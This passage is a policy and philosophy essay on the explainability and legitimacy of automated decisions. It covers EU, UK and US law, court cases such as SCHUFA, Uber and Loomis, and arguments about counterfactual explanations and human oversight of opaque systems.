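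Participants wrote their own prompts, so the answers differed, although the New York University student newspaper WSN (2026) reported that they were identical. All the answers came from the same model, and the researchers assigned the delays at random, so the delay did not indicate how good an answer was. Tan told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to look more powerful "could just make it slow". McDermott added artificial delays to his lookup table for a similar reason, to make it pass for a person doing sums.

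This doesn't contradict Efendić and colleagues, who expected slowness to help an algorithm on tasks that people think are hard for it. The two experiments also differ in that participants in one read about delays and compared fast advice with slow, while each participant in the other sat through a single length of delay. In the chatbot experiment, longer waits didn't noticeably change what people did, such as how often they wrote new prompts. It therefore shows an effect on opinions of the answers, but not on reliance as defined in the table at the start.

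A much larger study suggests that how an answer appears on the screen can matter more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. From March 2026, if a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or reuse an old one. New answers appeared word by word, while reused answers appeared in full almost at once.

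Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared votes on 265 texts that the site had delivered both gradually and all at once. Excluding ties, a text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage.

Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not get detectably more votes. Across 324,029 conversations in which busy servers caused some of the delays, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling did make visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. The study doesn't establish why gradual display helps. People may see it as a sign of work, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears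 at a readable pace.

Either way, votes meant to judge a text depend partly on how it is delivered, and websites of this kind use such votes to rank models. The finding also complicates the hiring experiment, where one group watched the model's reasoning appear word by word while the comparison group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Some of the first group's extra trust may have come from watching the text appear. Showing the same reasoning to another group all at once would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of its delivery.

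## When the law requires institutions to give reasons

In many places, a bank that uses a computer to refuse a loan must tell the applicant something about the decision. Depending on the law, she may be entitled to the reasons for her own refusal, a general account of how the system works, or a review by a human. Hardly any law entitles her to evidence that the system is usually right, which is what a reliabilist would ask for first.

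| Rule | Reasons for this decision | General account of the system | Evidence of reliability | Human review or a way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, on request | Yes | No | Yes, in most cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements | The system's role | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about the decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| US credit rules | Yes | No | Only if the system scores age | No |
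| Proposed US Rule of Evidence 707 | No | No | Yes | Yes, by objecting in court |
| California's rules from 2027 | Yes, on request | Yes | No | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously, as being refused a loan or a job usually does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

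Article 15 entitles her to ask what data an organisation holds about her. If it makes automated decisions about her, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information without waiting for a request.

The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, not in these articles. The preamble isn't binding by itself, so scholars argued for years over whether the regulation creates a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gives people only a right to be told in general terms how a system works. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still called the existence of a true right "contested" and read the articles as mainly granting information about decision-making processes.

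### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments

The EU's Court of Justice first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a score, and a bank had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been reached, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the bank had made the decision.

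On 7 December 2023 the court held (case C-634/21) that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender's response depends mainly on the score. According to a paper from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, this applies even if a human makes the final decision. If the calculation didn't count as a decision, the applicant would get no explanation, because the lender would have to explain the score without knowing how it was calculated, and the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

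The next case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked what the finding was based on. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to her personal data to reach the result. However complex the system is, the company must tell her which of her data it used and how, concisely and in a form she can easily follow.

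The court also held that a company doesn't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The information is meant to let her challenge the decision, so she needs to see whether a fact about her was wrong and whether it counted against her. A neural network's formula wouldn't show her either, and a complete list of its multiplications would make the one fact she could dispute hard to find.

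The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. But on its own, it can leave out a lot. A bank might correctly tell an applicant that two more years in her job would have got her the loan, but unless it also tells her what start date it has on file, she can't discover that the date is wrong.

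If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The judgment doesn't require the company to show how well its scores predict who will pay.

These duties also bind public bodies. An annex about the Dutch tax authority, published in the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen (official publications), cites the 2025 judgment for the rule that people must be able to recognise an automated decision and get an explanation of it. According to the annex, the authority did not regularly check all its departments for discriminatory processing. In some cases no human took part in the decisions, or it was unknown whether one did.

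### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's special duties apply only when a decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

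The right exists only for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and some police and court work. Mammography software is not on the list, because medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act. So the patient with the flagged scan has no such right under Article 86. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

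An explanation of the system's role may reveal much less than an explanation of its output. A bank could tell an applicant that a model gave her a high risk score and that a loan officer considered this together with her income. This would explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was high. Courts may interpret the article more broadly, but its wording doesn't require them to.

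It is also unclear when the right begins. An EU law of 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems, and the new date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's proposal for this delay covered the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. If the final law postponed only the sections in the proposal, then on a literal reading people already have the right. But the postponed sections include the rule that defines high-risk systems, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Unless a court decides otherwise, it would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

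### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 had little to do with opacity. From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB (the board of European data protection authorities), reports that 171 French drivers complained. The case went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and had not told drivers enough about them.

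CNIL, France's data protection authority, worked on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

Uber has appealed, so the fine is not final. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts it at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%.

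Uber also says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily or on suspicion of fraud, so it would be unfair to the authority to judge the fine by dividing it by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver. The authority hasn't published a total number of affected drivers.

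A company can break Article 22 with a simple and accurate rule. "Your average rating is below our minimum" is a clear reason, and applying it doesn't require a neural network. But a driver who received it would still have had nobody to tell that, say, a group of passengers had marked him down out of prejudice. The findings that the EDPB summarises concern the lack of human involvement and the missing information, not how often the software was wrong.

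Having an employee click "confirm" is also not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on another group of drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role in the decisions little more than symbolic.

Some laws require reasons for a decision whether or not a machine was involved. An article on the legal news site Mondaq cites the EU's Digital Services Act. A website that removes a user's post or blocks her account for breaking its terms must give her a statement of reasons and disclose any use of automation. The rule avoids disputes about how much a human contributed, but it covers only hosting services.

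### The Dutch draft on opaque models

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on how to explain automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the two kinds of explanation they distinguish. The organisation should give everyone a *general* explanation, usually before the decision, covering the kinds of data it may use and roughly how much each factor counts. A person who asks should also get a *specific* explanation, covering the data used in her case, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and how these relate to the outcome.

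The draft mentions a Finnish man whose loan application a computer turned down. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This is the best kind of case for a right to reasons, because the explanation gave him grounds for a complaint that he could hardly have found any other way. No figure for the system's overall accuracy would have revealed those grounds.

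PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) says the draft ranks models by how easily people can explain them. Short rule lists and simple formulas, such as a house price of €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, are the easiest. Larger models rank in the middle if an organisation can make them partly transparent with SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations. The authority is wary of these methods and cites a study that found none of them yet explains a decision completely enough for a person to check it.

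Opaque models are at the other end. Many factors interact in them, and no available technique recovers how the inputs relate to the output. According to the authority, no techniques yet appear to explain such models well enough for automated decisions. Before using such a model, an organisation must therefore work out whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain. In describing *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a CPDP workshop on the draft, the authority cites the spread of language models in workplace software as a reason for concern and promises final guidance later in the year.

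The draft also rules out asking a language model to explain itself. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has explained why the answer is correct but not how the system produced it. The draft is right about what Article 15 requires, because the court asked for the procedure actually applied, and a model's stated reasons may not reflect that procedure.

Mondaq's article takes the draft to mean that it may be practically impossible to make lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model, and calls this one of the strictest positions so far. It responds that the laws generally don't demand a perfect reconstruction of every step. A business can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, how it validated the model and what human review is available. Such a description would be useful, and the validation details would give applicants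 some evidence of reliability. But it would be much the same for every applicant, so it probably falls short of what the Court of Justice requires institutions to explain about the use of one person's data.

I think the authority is too pessimistic about some opaque models. Even if nobody understands a bank's model, the bank can find a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model on an altered application, and the court has suggested that information like this may be enough. If the bank uses a language model, it would have to repeat the test, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. This method works for an application made up of a few separate facts, but it works badly for a job applicant's two-page letter. Thousands of changes in wording might reverse the result and few of them would mean anything to her, so the authority's doubts seem justified for decisions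 of that sort.

The draft adopts an Amsterdam court's view that organisations should avoid words like "may", "could" and "possibly" in explanations because they are unclear. This advice could do harm because methods for explaining complex models often disagree about which factor mattered most, and an organisation that can't write "may" has to present one method's answer as fact. Vague wording can be a way of telling people nothing, so it would be better to let organisations express uncertainty as long as they state what they are uncertain about.

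In a survey for the authority, nearly two in five of 1,480 Dutch residents didn't know they had the right to ask for human intervention. A proposed EU law would change the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions. Several experts objected that this goes beyond the technical adjustments such a law is meant for (Staten-Generaal, 2026).

### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but relaxed them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent to automate an important decision. Mills & Reeve explain that it can rely on its "legitimate interests", a much wider basis, if it tells people about the decisions and lets them contest the result and get a human review. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, still face tighter limits.

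In the EU, the organisation must first show that one of the exceptions allows it to automate the decision. In the UK, it may usually go ahead, and the person is protected mostly by what she can do afterwards. That protection depends on people's willingness to use it, and in the experiment with imagined court rulings, people who received an explanation were less inclined to appeal.

The Act requires "information" about decisions, which could allow very thin explanations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, seems unwilling to accept them. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, its draft guidance asks for clear and meaningful explanations of how decisions are made and treats explainability as a legal requirement, even for complex models. The ICO's older guide, *What goes into an explanation?*, separates explanations of the *process*, meaning how an organisation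 designed and ran its system, from explanations of the *outcome* for one person. A refused applicant will usually want an explanation of the outcome, which an organisation with an opaque model will find much harder to write than an explanation of the process.

### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that denies an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

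However, the official commentary on the rule says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the reasons for a low score. The lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. Suppose the bank in the earlier example gives 0.02 points for every $1,000 of income and 0.1 for every year in the current job. The refused applicant earns $30,000 and has been in her job for one year. People who just passed average $32,000 and 2.6 years, while all applicants average $45,000 and 1.5 years.

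| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on time in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 0.04 | 0.16 | Time in job |
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.05 | Income |

Both results are correct, and the formula is completely transparent. With only two factors, the bank could report both. With fifty factors and room to report only four, the choice of comparison can determine which facts the applicant learns. So even when the model is transparent, "the main reason" for a refusal is less definite than the law suggests.

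In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew much of its guidance in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from the guidance.

Regulation B contains one real test of reliability. A lender may let a scoring system count an applicant's age only if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", which includes periodic checks that it still predicts well. Even then, the system may not count old age against an applicant. Lenders don't have to meet this standard of soundness to score an applicant's income or time in a job.

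### Loomis and the Houston teachers

US courts have also had to decide whether constitutional due process lets public bodies rely on secret scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged the six-year prison sentence a Wisconsin judge gave him after seeing a report in which COMPAS rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret, and that the score was based on groups of people rather than on him.

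The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the defendant could see his scores and correct the answers about himself used to calculate them, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that courts may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the score to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

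So Loomis was entitled to the judge's reasons but not to an explanation of how the program scored him, and the lack of a local validation study led only to a warning. It is doubtful that a warning makes a judge give a score less weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS works.

Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district could dismiss them for low scores, which a private company calculated from pupils' test results. The company kept its software secret, so no teacher could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. It rejected their separate claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments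 use quite imprecise measures. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

The cases are compatible, because the Wisconsin court insisted that the score did not decide the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job over a low score. Still, the Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the inputs, while the Houston court wanted the teachers to be able to check the calculation as well.

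Both cases concerned secrecy, and the Houston test may not work well for systems that are opaque for other reasons. If a school district used a neural network and gave teachers its weights, an expert could verify every score without learning why the network gave a teacher a low one.

### Proof of reliability in Rule 707

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is much closer to reliabilism. American federal courts already test expert opinions under Rule 702. The party that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Rule 707 would hold machine output to the same standard when a party presents it without an expert.

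The committee's draft note tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether somebody has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. Judges would thus have to decide which past cases count, the problem philosophers have been unable to solve in general. The rule would not require anyone to explain why the machine gave its output. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments", which fits the view that we can trust a thermometer in a way we can't yet trust a network.

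Critics object that existing rules are sufficient, and that the proposed rule might encourage parties to present machine output without an expert the other side could question. The second objection is serious, because a program can't answer questions under oath about its weaknesses. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

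### State rules and the human in the loop

From 2027, California, Colorado and Connecticut will have their own rules on automated decisions. In California, businesses will have to notify people before using an automated system for an important decision and, on request, tell them about its logic and the result in their case. People will be able to opt out, except in some hiring and work allocation decisions or when the business offers an appeal to a human. Mondaq's article stresses that the hiring exception removes only the opt-out, so a rejected job applicant can still ask how the system treated her data.

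California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. To count as a human decision-maker, a person has to review the output, know how to use it and have the authority to change the decision. As under the GDPR, someone who just approves whatever the system recommends doesn't count, and if a reviewer never departs from its recommendations, that may suggest she is approving them automatically.

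This is weaker evidence than it seems when the system is good. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and a careful reviewer catches every mistake. The chance that she has nothing to correct in 100 cases is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

so about one such reviewer in eight would look like a rubber stamp. Over 1,000 cases the chance is practically zero, but a reviewer who overruled the system now and then at random would pass that test too. A regulator could learn more by slipping in some applications with known errors and seeing whether she finds them. With an opaque system she may well miss those that don't show in the file, even if she is doing her best, because she has nothing to compare the system's score with.

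The quality of human review matters less in Colorado and Connecticut. Their rules can still cover a system whose output gets careful and independent review, if that output materially influences the decision or is a substantial factor in it. A person therefore doesn't have to prove that the reviewer wasn't paying attention before she can use her rights there. But Colorado excludes some uses for fraud prevention, so its law might not help drivers suspended in the way Uber's were.

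## Whether institutions may legitimately rely on opaque systems

Suppose a welfare office uses a neural network to decide claims for a disability benefit. The office uses it to refuse a woman's claim, and nobody there can tell her why. She appeals, and a year later a tribunal finds from her medical records that she never met the conditions. The refusal was correct, so she hasn't lost any money she was entitled to. If the network is usually right about claims like hers, a reliabilist would add that the office was justified in believing its output.

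Many people would still think that the office did something wrong. They doubt the decision's *legitimacy*, meaning the office's right to make it this way, which is separate from whether the decision was accurate. Smart and colleagues had similar doubts about black boxes in court, but it isn't obvious what the office did wrong if its decision was correct.

### What people can do with reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks that reasons matter because of what people can do with them. Her 2022 article *The Right to Explanation* begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the charge or the rules behind it, he can't contest it and couldn't have avoided it. Vredenburgh says he lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. She argues that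 people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't avoid, provided that explaining isn't too burdensome.

This explains one wrong in the welfare case. The woman spent a year on a hopeless appeal that she might have dropped if she had known the reasons for the decision. A neighbour with a valid claim might have received the same uninformative letter and given up. The point about planning is weaker here than for a loan, since nobody should try to become more disabled to qualify, but the woman still needed to know whether she could count on the money.

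Vredenburgh calls for a fairly modest kind of explanation. Officials should describe the general rules and say why they are appropriate, and experts should help people use this information free of charge. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian system used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

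But anyone can state Robodebt's rule in a sentence, and a neural network may have no such rule. Vredenburgh suggests describing a complex system with a simpler model that imitates it, which invites Rudin's objection that the imitation will be wrong about some people. Vredenburgh accepts that some descriptions will be inaccurate, and says that what follows depends on the stakes. If an institution imposes serious harms or decides on important entitlements, people's right to an explanation prohibits opaque procedures that don't let them understand how to meet the rules. If it distributes advantages that people compete for, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as no competitor knows more than the others. On this view, the welfare office probably shouldn't use its network.

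### Power that citizens can check

Other philosophers ask whether decisions can be justified to the whole political community. Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that public decisions must be justifiable by principles that citizens share. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, quote his warning against decisions that depend on "controversial propositions which citizens might reasonably reject". An office that could defend its refusals only by saying "the network is usually right" would ask citizens to accept whatever principles the network embodies.

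Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that power over people should serve good ends, follow proper procedures and belong to someone with the right to use it, so justifiable outcomes are not enough. His *publicity requirement* is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the procedures are proper and the people in charge have that right. Otherwise citizens can't hold officials to account, and authorising them is like consenting to something without knowing what it is.

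Lazar thinks that a person who receives a correct but illegitimate decision might have no valid complaint of her own, though she may have one if the institution denied her due process. The rest of the community clearly does have a valid complaint, because it is entitled to decide who exercises power and how. As a member of the community, she shares that complaint even if she has no other.

In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 special litter constables at random and keeps no record of who was picked. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey, since the constable can't prove his authority. This is plausible, but a badge would solve the problem without anyone needing to know how the computer made its choices. The example supports keeping a public record of who has authority, which an office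 that uses an opaque network can do.

The office can meet many of Lazar's other demands without understanding the network. It can publish the legal rules that the network is meant to apply and the data used to train it. It can test whether like cases get like treatment by changing only a claimant's race and running the network again. It can also test whether decisions are *robust*, meaning that they don't depend on trivial details or arbitrary choices by the engineers. For example, engineers could train two networks that each decide about 95% of claims correctly. If the networks make different mistakes, they could disagree on up to 10% of claims, and the results of those claims would depend on which network the office installed. The office could compare the networks to find out whether the woman's refusal was correct only by luck.

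It is much harder to show that a network decides for the right reasons. Lazar imagines a person who runs her life by horoscopes and happens to do well. She seems less in control than somebody who makes the same choices and understands why they are good, and he thinks the same is true of a community that relies on systems it doesn't understand. The comparison fits a well-tested network a little poorly, because she succeeds by accident. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice without understanding it is a closer match, and she has at least one good reason to follow it.

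Lazar answers the medical comparison by saying that we can tolerate opaque treatments because trials measure their results and because we have reason to trust our doctors, whose interests are aligned with ours. A welfare office saves money whenever it refuses a claim, so its interests may conflict with the claimant's. It can still supply some of the evidence that trials provide for treatments. If tribunals decided a random sample of claims without seeing the network's answers, citizens would learn how often the network was right. Measuring accuracy would be harder for a program that predicts crimes, since a person imprisoned because of its prediction has little chance to prove it wrong.

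### Losing a part in decisions

The philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithms *algocracy* and compares it with rule by experts. In a 2016 passage that Müller quotes, he warns of processes that "constrain and limit opportunities for human participation". Better accuracy wouldn't remove this worry. Members of a parliament can debate whether a claimant's savings should count against her, but not a combination of 400 details in her file that nobody can put into words.

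However, citizens have never taken part in most decisions about individual claims. They elect representatives, who pass laws and delegate the rest to officials, and few voters could explain the tax code. Citizens could still decide which data an opaque network may use, and whether refusing a valid claim is worse than paying an invalid one. They would lose control over details that the law leaves open. Officials used to settle these details by judgements that citizens could at least question, but a network may settle them without anyone noticing.

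### Are human officials any less opaque?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people may demand more explanation from machines than they get from officials. They review evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems too, and suspect that people set the standard for machines too high because they overestimate how transparent humans are. When a judge explains a sentence, she cites her aims and beliefs and doesn't describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be similar, and needn't describe the program's inner workings.

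Another argument for relying on opaque systems is that a less accurate explainable system would harm more people. Suppose 10,000 people make valid claims, and an explainable system wrongly refuses 4% of them while an opaque one wrongly refuses 2%. Choosing the explainable system would deny 200 more people money they are entitled to. Psychologists quoted in The Psychologist warn that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate humans may be "detrimental to social welfare". The magazine adds that someone must first show that the algorithms are more accurate.

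But this comparison leaves out appeals. If 10% of the 200 people whom the opaque system wrongly refuses win on appeal, 180 are left without their money. The explainable system wrongly refuses 400, so it would leave fewer than 180 only if more than 55% of them won their appeals. Reasons might help that many people win, but this can't be assumed, since explanations made people less inclined to appeal in the experiment with imagined court rulings. Rudin also points out that a simple system is sometimes just as accurate, in which case the office doesn't face this choice.

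Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Huang and Grote describe the related criticism that demands for transparency often go well beyond what anyone expects of public policy or even good science.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue against Zerilli and colleagues that algorithms should sometimes be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. They give two arguments for this double standard and identify two kinds of situation in which it applies, so their claim is compatible with equal standards elsewhere. They also mention a position between theirs and that of Zerilli and colleagues, on which a double standard is not always required.

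Lazar doubts that human institutions are as opaque as the critics suggest. An office can explain which procedure an official followed, what evidence she had and who authorised her, all without reading her mind. This is a good reply to the claim that human institutions can't be legitimate either. But it also helps defenders of opaque systems, because an office could answer most of the same questions about a network.

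The scale on which institutions use a network is a better reason to treat it differently. Lazar points out that a company whose program many courts use can influence decisions across all of them, which no single judge could do. Officials can also catch each other's mistakes. If they wrongly refuse one valid claim in 20, and a second official's mistakes are independent of the first one's, only one valid claim in 400 will be refused twice. Running the same network twice gives no such protection. So an institution that replaces many officials with one network needs other ways to find mistakes, even if the network is no more opaque than each official was.

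An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing standard for explaining decisions whether or not an agency uses AI. The agency would give its reasons in ordinary language and remain fully responsible for them. This works well when the reasons are enough to settle the claim. For example, "Your income is above the limit" justifies a refusal if it is true and the law sets that limit, just as a valid proof justifies a theorem no matter who found it. The approach works badly when the law leaves room for judgement, because the agency could then write plausible reasons for almost any answer the AI gave.

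### What a counterfactual explanation lets a person challenge

Counterfactual explanations seem like an easy way to give people reasons, because an institution can find them without understanding its network. Huang and Grote ask how much these explanations help someone contest a decision. They define *contestability* as providing information that a person can use to demand that an institution revoke a decision. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. They contrast this with *recourse*, which helps a person get a better result next time.

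Recourse and contestability usually call for different information. If a job applicant learns that one more internship would have got him an interview, he can use that to improve his next application. Learning that he would have got the interview if he were white doesn't help him with the next application, but it gives him a strong complaint about this one. Both statements can be true, so an employer could truthfully mention the internship and leave out race. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on the statement about race even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. That seems right, because which change counts as "smallest" depends on how someone chose to measure the changes.

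Testing one feature at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. If there are $n$ yes-or-no features that shouldn't count, the number of changes to test is

$$2^n - 1$$

which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten. If the model has no entry for race, nobody can make the change directly, although a postcode may be standing in for it.

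A person may also need more than the right counterfactual to make a case. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, for several low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. Huang and Grote say that even if a better score would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the score and had little bearing on the work. Vredenburgh notes that Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family who could recognize that a bad score might point to discrimination.

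Sometimes a model's pattern is sound in general but doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun, but wouldn't if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can object that the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. The example is more complicated than they allow, since thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. Yaojun may have refuted the model's apparent reason and still be at high risk, so he has grounds for a review but not necessarily for a different result.

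Their last kind of case is a simple mistake in the data, such as a bank's file that overstates a mortgage applicant's debts. A counterfactual will reveal the mistake only if it happens to mention the incorrect entry, so the bank would do better to show the applicant her file.

Some complaints concern the whole system. A health program might use patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they are, and so underestimate the needs of people who couldn't get treatment. Altering one patient's record would show which details affect the program's prediction, but not that it is predicting the wrong thing.

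| What went wrong | Can a counterfactual reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex counted | Yes, if somebody tests the right change | Tests of many applications by an auditor |
| The file is wrong | Only if it mentions the wrong entry | Showing the person her file |
| The pattern doesn't fit this person | It reveals the pattern, but not that it doesn't fit | Help from someone with expert knowledge |
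| The system predicts the wrong thing | No | A review of what it was built to predict |
| The office had no authority to use it | No | A public record of who approved it |

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with a case worker's help. They limit the number because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A person with 20 questions could check her main suspicions but could not test all 1,023 combinations, so that work is better left to an auditor. The case worker should probably not work for the office, since its staff may have reasons not to look for its mistakes. Huang and Grote do not settle how much an institution should have to spend on this.

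### What a human overseer needs to know

Institutions often put a person in charge of an opaque system to address worries about it. Using mainly military examples, Wood and Rebera (2026) warn in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that this doesn't guarantee control. The overseer may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow all its steps, react too slowly or trust it too readily.

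In one of their examples, security software flags an unarmed man as a threat. An operator looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon and does nothing further. Her review is genuine even if she knows nothing about the software, because she has evidence of her own and can recognise a weapon.

A welfare official who sees only "unlikely to qualify: 0.93" has nothing comparable to the video. To review the refusal, she needs the claimant's medical records, the legal conditions, time to compare them and the power to overrule the network. If her office gives her 200 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, she has under two and a half minutes for each. With enough time, she could decide the claim without the network, so its opacity would hardly matter, but the office would save little work. If the network predicts something no official could judge from the file, such as whether a claimant will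 commit fraud next year, she can check that the file is accurate but can't tell whether the prediction is right.

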